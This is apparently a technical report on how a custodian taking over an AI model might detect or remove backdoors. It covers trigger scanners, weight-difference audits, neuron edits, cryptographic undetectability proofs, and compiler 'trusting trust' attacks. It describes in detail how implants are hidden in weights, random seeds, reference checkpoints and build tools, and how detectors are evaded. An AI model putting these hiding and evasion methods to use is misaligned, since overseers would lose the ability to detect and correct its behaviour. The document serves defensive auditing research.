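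Sparse autoencoders have been less useful for finding triggers than for finding the broad objective in the auditing game. Khilar describes one attempt that found triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

### Scanning for triggers

A trigger scanner searches for a backdoor's trigger using only the model, which is difficult because the number of possible phrases is enormous. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find planted triggers, methods that searched step by step recovered about 16% of them, a result the organisers compared to sampling sentences at random.

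In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search with three signatures of a backdoored model. One lies in attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In a backdoored model the trigger's tokens attend to one another almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and a plot of the attention shows two separate triangles. The output also becomes less random. For a model that gives the possible next tokens the probabilities *pᵢ*, randomness is the entropy

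*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

which is high when many continuations are plausible, as at the start of a poem, and close to zero when the trigger forces a fixed reply.

Another signature is that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. When the researchers gave such a model only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, it often reproduced fragments of its poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger. The last signature is that part of the trigger phrase often activates the backdoor as well as the whole phrase does. In some models a single token is enough, so a scanner does not have to guess the exact wording.

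The scanner takes the model's files, extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments, scores each by the three signatures and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour and no further training, and it only runs the model forwards, so it needs relatively little computation. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both clean and with planted backdoors, and reported a low rate of false alarms without giving a figure in its announcement. Khilar cites a scanner that uses the same attention signal, probably this one, as detecting 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

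Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component among several. It works best on triggers that produce a fixed reply, has more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing many forms of insecure code, and may miss some other kinds of trigger. It should be most useful against basic backdoors and of little use against a narrow or general loyalty, which has no trigger phrase to reconstruct. The largest model tested was also hundreds of times smaller than the largest models a frontier laboratory might hand over.

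### Comparing weights with an earlier copy

If the custodian has an earlier version of the model, it can subtract one set of weights from the other:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(reference).

The difference between the two versions contains everything that training changed, including any hidden behaviour added in between. Abilities that both versions share, such as grammar and arithmetic, mostly cancel out.

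Detectors for adapters examine such a difference directly. An adapter is a small file that stores the changes from a low-compute form of fine-tuning separately from the main weights. According to Khilar, several detectors separate poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly on the models they were built for. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The detectors first need a large labelled collection of adapters to learn from, and Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned ones for each base model. In the one test across sizes that Khilar cites, AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, and the score thresholds for flagging an adapter did not carry over from one model to the next. A custodian that took over a single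 frontier model would have no such collection for it, and no published evidence that a detector would work at that size.

Khilar tried to find the trigger itself without ever running the suspect model. Suppose that *x*(*k*) is the list of numbers with which token *k* reaches a given layer, as measured in the trusted original. The method computes how strongly the change in the weights acts on that token,

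σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖,

averaged over the matrices that read the token. Taken raw, this number is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same model amplifies much the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. The method therefore also measures a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same original, and converts each score into

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*),

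where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and the standard deviation for that token among the clean versions. The output is the token with the highest *z* in any of the early layers.

Khilar settled on the procedure and then tested it on triggers invented afterwards. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two families of small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. In one case the method picked out one word of a two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Five clean fine-tunes and a separate clean reference are enough, and the custodian can make all of these itself if it trusts the original model. However, the models had at most half a billion weights, and the task was an artificial one about capital cities. A related test for whether a model has any backdoor wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a different learning rate, until Khilar rescaled the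 differences.

The method failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. When Khilar added the detector's formula to the training as a penalty, the backdoor worked as well as before, the model's normal accuracy did not change, and the method did not identify the trigger in either of the two designs tested. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so a longer list of candidates might recover it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that list would produce.

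Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion weights. They planted five backdoors, one of them in two ways, and trained a second version of each of the six resulting models that left as little trace as possible on ordinary inputs, for twelve test cases in all. Some methods compared output probabilities on ordinary text, others the activations, and others the weights. Each method produced ranked lists of words, and the researchers scored how high each list placed a word that named the hidden behaviour. The best method breaks Δ*W* into its strongest directions and translates each one into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. It placed a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases.

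The score is useful only to researchers who already know the answer. An auditor would have to read the lists and notice something out of place, such as unexplained references to whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a twin of each backdoored model on the same prompts with normal answers, and two of their apparent detections turned up in the twins too. A difference in weights shows what training changed, which may or may not be malicious. They also found one kind of evasion that defeats comparisons of outputs and activations and another that defeats comparisons of weights. No single method resisted both, so an auditor should use more than one. Their experiments assume that the original model was benign.

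### Edits made directly to the weights

Somebody who can write to a model's files can change a few numbers by hand to add an implant without training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed this in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). Changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers, was enough to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. Performance on ordinary tests fell only slightly. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

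The researchers then tried to detect these edits without any reference for comparison. They had 114 edited models, all variants of three originals, and 103 unedited public ones. They gave two frontier AI models two hours to audit each one and judge it tampered, clean or undetermined. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra called 83 of the edited models tampered and none clean, but it reached a verdict on only one of the unedited models, which it wrongly called tampered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called 96 of the unedited models clean, but also called 47 of the edited ones clean. A custodian could use Astra's tampered verdicts, but would learn almost nothing when it didn't give one. Opus 5.5 reached more verdicts, but its clean verdicts were less reliable than Astra's tampered ones.

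Zeng and colleagues also built a conventional detector from five measurements of how far single neurons in the last layer stand out from the rest. On 66 models not used in its training, it caught 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited models were made with the same technique from the same three originals, and the researchers say tests on other kinds of edit are still needed.

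Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". A detector without the original weights can raise a well-founded alarm about one known family of edits, but it misses some and flags about one clean model in ten. A custodian who has the original does not need to know what an edit looks like. If the two files should be identical, comparing their hashes will show whether they are. If the model has since had legitimate fine-tuning, that will usually have made small changes across the weights, whereas an edit of this kind makes large changes to a few neurons.

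Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, raised another objection in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He noted that Microsoft's blog post gave no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The paper does give detection and false alarm rates, but it does not address attackers who design around the scanner. Khilar's experiment used a different method, but it suggests that Kirkwood is right to worry about them.

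### The clean reference after a transfer

An outgoing controller is the best-informed attacker these methods could face. It can read every paper described here, run each published scanner on its own model before delivery, and adjust the implant until none of them detects it. The custodian can respond by keeping its list of tests secret, and by keeping the delivered weights and scanning them again with new methods that the outgoing controller couldn't have tested against. Neither measure would help against the backdoors that cryptographers have proved undetectable.

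The larger difficulty is that the outgoing controller supplies both the model being audited and the earlier checkpoint used as the reference. In the research, an auditor receives a suspicious fine-tune of a public model and downloads the original from its developer, who had no part in the tampering. In a transfer, if the outgoing controller planted the implant before saving the earlier checkpoint, both files contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes it along with everything else they share. A custodian who takes the clean result at face value is then worse off than one with no reference at all.

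An outgoing controller could also deliberately tamper with the reference, for example by applying the same edit to an old checkpoint before handing it over. The custodian would then see a small, smooth difference between the two files, just as it would if neither had been tampered with.

An older reference is more likely to predate the implant, but it is harder to use. Months of legitimate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separate a model's last pretrained checkpoint from its release, and all of it ends up in Δ*W*. The published comparisons succeeded on models that had one short round of fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Nobody has shown that they work when the change includes the whole post-training of a frontier model. So the custodian has to choose between a recent checkpoint, which gives a small and readable difference but may contain the implant, and an old one, which may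 be clean but leaves too much to search.

Copies of the model outside the outgoing controller's reach are worth looking for. A cloud company may have hosted the model, a government institute may have kept a version it tested, or a customer may have installed one on its own machines. Comparing the weights with such a copy would show whether they changed after the copy was made, so a copy from well before the transfer would be especially useful. The comparison would not reveal an implant that was already in the version everyone received.

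### What an independent checkpoint trail would change

During training, a laboratory could give an outside body each checkpoint as well as its hash, and the body could digitally sign and date the record of each one. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Microsoft is moving in this direction for commercial models. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, lists provenance checks, a restriction to trusted publishers and cryptographic signatures among the defences the company is developing.

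Zeng and colleagues describe signed manifests that record a model's origin, its relation to earlier versions and its fine-tuning. They add that a signature does not prove a file safe. A hash does not either. If the only signature is the outgoing controller's, the custodian is still relying on the party it doubts. A dated signature from an outside body would prevent the outgoing controller from later doctoring an old checkpoint to match the delivered model.

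A series of deposits also eases the choice between recent and old references. The total change from the first checkpoint to the last is the sum of the changes between neighbours,

*Wₙ* − *W₀* = (*W₁* − *W₀*) + (*W₂* − *W₁*) + … + (*Wₙ* − *Wₙ₋₁*),

so the custodian can inspect one small step at a time. A hand edit to a few neurons would stand out in the step where it happened, instead of competing with months of ordinary change. The custodian could also see whether a step coincides with anything in the laboratory's history, such as the start of negotiations. A patient attacker could spread an implant over many steps, leaving only a little in each, and a behaviour learned from poisoned data during pre-training would look much like the rest of the learning around it.

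This inspection would need the files themselves, because the subtraction cannot be done on hashes. For the five-trillion-weight model in the first section, saving a snapshot every 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run would produce 100 snapshots totalling 1,000 terabytes, which a large data centre could manage. The deposit would give thieves one more place to steal the model from, so the outside body might hold encrypted copies while a separate party keeps the keys.

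If the deposits also include the hashes of the training data and the random seeds, the custodian can re-run the declared training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the deposited checkpoint. Re-running 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would take about 1% of the original run's compute. The two results will not match exactly, because of small numerical differences between machines, so somebody would first have to establish how much divergence is normal. A much larger gap would suggest a direct edit or undeclared data. The test would not expose poison in the declared data, because the re-run would reproduce its effects, but that data would then be on record for the custodian to read.

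## Proofs about backdoors that cannot be detected

For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can distinguish an honestly trained model from one with a backdoor, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be. In those cases, a better scanner would not help. Other theorems show when a custodian can reconstruct a backdoor, or remove one without finding it. Today's language models meet few of the conditions that all these results depend on.

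### What "undetectable" means

Suppose there are two ways to train a model. Honest training turns data and random numbers into a model. Altered training does the same but also produces a secret key, which lets its holder activate a backdoor. An auditor receives one model, does not know which process made it, and runs a test. The test's advantage is

advantage = |P(alarm | altered model) − P(alarm | honest model)|.

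An advantage of 1 means the test is always right, and 0 means it is no better than guessing. If no test has an advantage above 0.01, a scanner that catches 90% of altered models must also flag at least 89% of unaltered ones.

Undetectability, like an audit, can be black-box or white-box, and it also depends on the auditor's computing power. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can do much better than guessing at telling backdoored models from clean ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test can do much better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power, because the processes that produce clean and backdoored models have almost the same distribution of outputs. The usual measure of the difference between these distributions is total variation distance,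 which equals the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart.

Computational results depend on the assumption that some problem is hard to solve. Nobody has proved such an assumption, but much of modern encryption relies on similar ones. Most of the theorems also describe what happens as models grow, so a custodian cannot use them to work out how many years of computing exposing a backdoor in one particular model would take.

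### Hiding a backdoor from every efficient test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definitions and proofs. Its example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could keep a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, and sell this service to applicants. The theorems cover classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, not models that write text.

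The first theorem concerns an auditor who can only query the model. It assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. If they do, any training procedure can be altered to plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect through queries. As with a digital signature, only the holder of the key can produce a trigger. A custodian that had recorded the former owner activating the backdoor a hundred times still could not make a new trigger to test with.

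A custodian that holds the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism inside the model, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider it easy to discover by inspecting the weights. Even after it is discovered, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that activates it. The custodian might therefore locate the mechanism and remove it without seeing it work.

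In the second theorem, which is white-box, the auditor has the training data as well as the weights. The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the training procedure draws at random and never adjusts, so only the output layer learns. The 2022 paper has two versions of the proof. One version assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a grid with very many dimensions, which is also the assumption behind encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The other version assumes that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group planted in a large random network of links. In both versions, the altered training runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but its random numbers conceal a secret while looking random to any efficient test.

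Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because comparing a single triggered input with its original reveals the key. A custodian that caught the former owner using it once could then recognise and test for it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a network as one of similar size that gives the same outputs but whose weights do not change under ordinary training. An outgoing controller would gain little from this after a transfer, since the custodian would notice as soon as it tried to fine-tune the model. The paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

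### An alteration that unlimited computing power cannot reliably find

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the limit on the auditor's computing power and extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Their theorem holds under three constraints on the network:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, which compresses *n* input values into a smaller number *m*. Training never changes it.
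- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that a small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in what comes out, and the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

Any efficient training procedure for such networks can be altered so that its models are almost indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, even to someone who can see every weight. The total variation distance between the two distributions of models is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The altered procedure differs only in how it draws the random numbers for the first layer. This part of the theorem needs no unproven assumption.

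The backdoor lets the key holder take any input and produce a different one to which the model gives almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues use the lattice assumption to prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs that are nearly as close. The key holder's pairs are closer by a factor of at least about

2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Take a network that compresses a million input values into 10,000. Then 2^(*n*/*m*) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and √(*nm*) is 100,000, so the factor is about 10²⁵ divided by β. The best possible test would have an advantage of roughly 0.1, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Stronger compression makes the backdoor both more powerful and harder to find.

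An auditor can reach an advantage of that order by summing the squares of the first layer's weights, because the total is slightly lower, on average, in altered models than in honest ones. A custodian that received hundreds of independently trained models from the same suspect could pool this faint signal, but a transfer usually delivers one model or several versions of it, all descended from the same random first layer.

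This backdoor is also less versatile than a trigger phrase, because it only makes the model treat two inputs alike. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that somebody could use it to get false results from a sensitive system, for example by making a screening model let through something it should stop. They also suggest a legitimate use, since the key can prove who trained a model. If an outgoing controller planted the backdoor as a mark of ownership, the agreement could require it to reveal the key at the transfer.

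The same paper shows a weakness in the 2022 lattice result. The backdoor is well hidden, but the key gives its owner no special power, because somebody without the key can efficiently fool the model better than the key holder can.

### Backdoors taught through labels

An attacker who can only add training examples has far less scope than one who controls the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned data, which show the model which inputs should produce the malicious response. Let *V* be the attacker's secret rule, with *V*(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Let *B* be a check that determines from a model's output whether the backdoor fired. The proof takes four steps:

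1. The attacker labels a set *S* of examples according to *V* and trains a model on it.
2. If the backdoor works, the model fires on nearly all triggers and on very few other inputs.
3. The program *h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*) therefore predicts *V*, so installing the backdoor is the same as learning *V* from the examples in *S*.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same training procedure and obtain an equally good copy of *V*.

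If *V* is easy to learn, the defender can reconstruct it. If *V* is too hard to learn, perhaps because it depends on a cryptographic key, the attacker cannot teach it to the model either.

Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position. The hard rule, based on a problem related to lattices, combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. The defender also did about as well as the attacker on three published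 backdoors, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

The theorem is more useful against outsiders than against an outgoing controller. It assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the random numbers, edited the weights, or tailored the training inputs to a secret key, and an outgoing controller could have done all three.

The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger at work. Kaneko says that in practice these come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or incident investigations, and that access to the weights alone does not provide them. Right after a transfer, there may have been no incident to investigate.

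One of Kaneko's experiments partly gets round this. A search tool proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's own responses supplied the labels. The trigger was a set of secret phrases that all had to appear together. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten, the defender usually failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. But the experimenters had told the tool which response the inputs should produce. A custodian would have to guess the malicious response, and a general loyalty has no fixed response to search for.

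An outgoing controller with a backdoor to protect would deliver its training data without the attacker's examples. If the data were complete, the custodian would already have those examples and would only have to recognise them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Kaneko points to a method that a custodian can use without trigger examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

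They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels *u*. The program never receives the original question, so an attacker who sabotaged that particular sum gains nothing. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result shrinks the chance of error exponentially.

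The formal guarantee is that the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. This requires the model to be accurate on average, which the custodian can check on a random sample. It also requires the relationship between inputs and correct answers to have a suitable mathematical form, which the custodian generally has to assume. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove the guarantee for relationships close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. In these theorems, the inputs must also be spread evenly over a known region. They also show that no such method can work for every kind of data.

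Removing a backdoor can also make a model less accurate. For a linear relationship in *n* variables, the basic method's error can be about *n* times the model's usual error. A refined version, which assumes that the noise in the data is harmless, reduces the factor to about *n*^0.9. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the factor is on the order of (*nd*²)^*d*, or about 700 million for 100 variables and degree 3. The custodian would need to start with an extremely accurate model. However, the basic method needs no new data, and the number of queries does not grow with *n*.

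A custodian might use this on a narrow model that predicts a number, such as a credit score, if the relationship between the inputs and that number is simple enough. There is no known formula like this for the right summary of a report, and no way to recover that summary from a model's answers to other random requests. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real systems.

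Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed averaging a model's outputs over many slightly randomised copies of the input. This neutralises a backdoor if the random changes are larger than the attacker's change to the input. But as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out, an attacker targeting a particular input can corrupt the model's answers to that input and everything near it.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

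A custodian could instead leave the backdoor in place and check each input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an honest function from some class *F* and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker picks an altered function from the same class that differs from the honest one on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which after reading the function's full description.

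If computing power is unlimited, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(*F*), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. The defence works by learning from other inputs what the function ought to answer on the suspect one. It is reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*), so a very flexible class is protected only against very rare alterations.

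Christiano and colleagues show that, when computing power is realistically limited, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size with evenly spread inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, the class of all polynomial-size circuits (roughly, every program of practical size) cannot be defended efficiently. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original.

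The positive results depend on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues say that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. An outgoing controller chooses its trigger, so these results do not protect the custodian. The negative result still applies, because an attacker who can win with a random trigger can also win with one it chooses.

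### From image classifiers to language models

Two papers from 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability closer to models in use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter the final layers of trained image classifiers and add random noise to hide the change. Their proof assumes that Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of very many variables, is hard. If so, no efficient auditor with all the weights can tell the altered model from a copy with only the noise added. On one standard image dataset, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12.

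Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison is with the noisy copy, not the original model. A custodian with the original could see that somebody had added noise to the finished weights, which an honest developer would rarely have reason to do. The proof therefore matters most to a custodian who has no clean copy to compare against.

Eggen and colleagues also built their own backdoor, which amplifies patterns the model had already learned for telling its categories apart. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect it. Their setting also assumes that the auditor has no clean model. They tried five defences on two kinds of image classifier, and none removed the backdoor without ruining the model, though other defences might do better.

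Two partial results cover language models. Kalavasis and colleagues use obfuscation to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of models that includes some language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far from practical, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits, which no ordinary language model does. Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Eggen and colleagues note that nobody can efficiently find a trigger for that backdoor, even with the weights, but that the backdoor is not fully undetectable. A custodian might therefore notice something odd in the model without being able to find out what it does.

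| Result | Main conditions | Do today's language models meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues: hidden from queries | A classifier; one-way functions exist | Probably in effect, since a similar check could sit beside any model |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues: hidden from a reader of the weights | One hidden layer of random, untrained weights | No, they have many trained layers |
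| Bogdanov and colleagues: hidden from any test | Frozen random first layer, bi-Lipschitz later layers, whole-number inputs | Not in general, since they train their first layer |
| Choudhary and colleagues: hidden from a reader of the weights | An image classifier; comparison with a noisy copy | No |
| Kaneko: the defender can reconstruct the rule | Backdoor taught through labels only; labelled triggers; a recognisable response | Sometimes, for simple backdoors |
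| Christiano and colleagues: the defender can spot the trigger | A random trigger and an efficiently learnable class | No, because the attacker chooses the trigger |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues: the defender can remove the backdoor | Correct answers follow a simple mathematical form | No, except perhaps on narrow tasks |

The black-box result matters most to a custodian of a language model because its assumption is mild and it does not depend on a special architecture. Under that assumption, no feasible amount of questioning can rule out a backdoor. The white-box theorems do not establish whether a former owner could hide a backdoor in a frontier model from somebody reading its weights, but the gap between the theorems and real models has narrowed since 2022.

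### Who chose the random numbers

In the white-box theorems of 2022 and of Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker alters only the random numbers, so an auditor could check every training example, every line of the algorithm and every update to the weights and find nothing wrong. The test described in the previous section, in which the custodian re-runs part of the training from a deposited checkpoint, has the same gap. If the starting weights already contain a secret, an honest re-run carries it forward, and the matching result looks like proof that nobody interfered.

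Backdoors have been hidden in random numbers before. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 paper, cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to have one.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three ways to secure the randomness used in training. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together through a protocol that is safe as long as at least one server is honest. They combine these with a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly, which takes considerably more computing than the training itself. They note that this approach suits a client who only rents computing power, and that the problem is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise,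 as a frontier laboratory does.

A custodian that takes over a finished model is too late for all three, but it can ask how the laboratory produced the initial weights. Training programs normally use a generator to expand a short number, the seed, into all their random numbers. If the laboratory kept the seed and the first checkpoint, the custodian can run a trusted copy of the generator and check whether it reproduces the initial weights. If it does, the outgoing controller could have planted a secret of this kind only by finding a seed whose output happened to contain one, not by choosing billions of numbers freely. It could still have tried many seeds and kept the most useful, and the check also depends on the quality of the generator.

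An outside body could close most of that gap in future training runs by choosing the seed after the laboratory has committed to its code and data. For existing models, the laboratory may not have kept the seed or the first checkpoint. In that case, the custodian could be sure of the randomness only by training a replacement model with its own seeds.

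## Training code and build tools: rebuilding from source

A custodian that trains a replacement model with its own seeds still has to run a training program, and the one it inherited came from the outgoing controller. An implant in that program could leave the present weights clean and alter every model the custodian trains afterwards, so audits of the present weights would not find it. The custodian can read the source code and rebuild the programs from it, but this works only if it can also trust the build tools.

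### What the source of an AI system includes

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can run. Most AI researchers write in Python, which a program called an interpreter runs without a separate compiling step. But Python training programs do nearly all their arithmetic in compiled libraries, which are collections of code that other programs call. Engineers pack a program, its libraries and its settings into a container so that it runs the same way on every machine.

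| Part | What it does | What a hidden change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data-processing code | Selects, filters and orders the training text | Add or remove examples in every future run |
| Training code | Updates the weights and scores answers in reinforcement learning | Reward behaviour that the custodian never asked for |
| Evaluation code | Tests models and reports their scores | Hide a fault, or make the worse of two models look better |
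| Serving code | Loads the weights and answers requests | Alter inputs or outputs while the weights stay clean |
| Libraries | Do arithmetic, draw random numbers, pass data between chips | Affect every program that calls them |
| Compilers and containers | Turn source into running programs and package them | Put something into a program that its source does not contain |

Such a change could be small because a simple backdoor needs few poisoned documents. If the data-processing code added these documents during the run, the stored dataset would look clean. So the custodian should use its own logging software to record the data that actually reaches the training program, and compare that record with the stored files.

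Serving code is easier to check because the custodian can replace it. The custodian can load the same weights into a publicly available serving program, turn off random sampling, and compare its output with the original program's. Tiny numerical differences will change occasional words, but if the original program inserts text into certain requests, the comparison should reveal it as long as the test includes one of those requests.

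### A compiler that hides its own implant

Reading source code protects the custodian only if the binary does what the source specifies. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explains why it might not. The lecture starts from the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to produce the next one.

He first gives a harmless example, in which programmers want the compiler to accept a new symbol for the character with numeric code 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source once and compile it. They can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the installed binary already holds the value and passes it on to each new version it compiles.

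Thompson altered the compiler so that it added a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second alteration made it add both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He then restored the compiler's original source. Readers would find nothing wrong in it, but recompiling it with the installed compiler would put the implant back.

Wheeler, whose countermeasure comes next, credits the first public description of this kind of attack to Karger and Schell's 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. He also writes that Thompson used the altered compiler against another group at Bell Labs, and that nobody ever detected it. But according to online discussions cited in a programmer's web notes, thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. That is weak evidence, though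 a fault like this could plausibly expose such an implant.

Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write themselves, but the danger to a custodian is narrower. AI laboratories mostly use public compilers such as GCC and Clang, which the outgoing controller didn't write, although it could have altered the copies on its own build machines. A custodian can replace those copies by installing the same compilers from an independent source. Risk remains if the laboratory wrote or modified a compiler itself, or if an implant reached the public version.

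### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, tests a suspect compiler with the help of a second one. He later made the method the subject of a doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), since the paper itself dates from 2005. Let *A* be the delivered compiler binary, *s* the source code that supposedly produced it, and *T* an unrelated compiler for the same language. Write *c*(*s*, *X*) for the binary that compiler *X* produces from *s*. The test has four steps:

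1. Compile *s* with *A* and check that the result is identical to *A*.
2. Compile *s* with *T*, which gives *B₁* = *c*(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again with *B₁*, which gives *B₂* = *c*(*s*, *B₁*).
4. Compare *B₂* with *A*, bit by bit.

The first step only shows that the compiler can reproduce itself. An altered compiler also passes, because it copies its implant into the new compiler.

In the second step, *T* translates the source in its own way, so *B₁* will be a different file from *A*. But if *s* is the true source of *A*, both files carry out the same instructions for how to compile a program. Given the same input they must produce the same output, so *B₂* must equal *A*. The suspect binary never runs in steps 2 and 3, and therefore cannot influence *B₂*. Here is how the test would go for a toy compiler, with invented file sizes:

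| File | *A* is honest | *A* carries an implant |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, as delivered | 1,000 bytes | 1,050 bytes |
| *c*(*s*, *A*) | 1,000 bytes, identical to *A* | 1,050 bytes, identical to *A* |
| *B₁*, from the second compiler | 1,300 bytes | 1,300 bytes |
| *B₂*, from *B₁* | 1,000 bytes, identical to *A* | 1,000 bytes, different from *A* |

The second compiler generates less compact code, so *B₁* is larger, but this does not affect *B₂*. If there is an implant, the last row shows the 50 bytes that do not come from the source.

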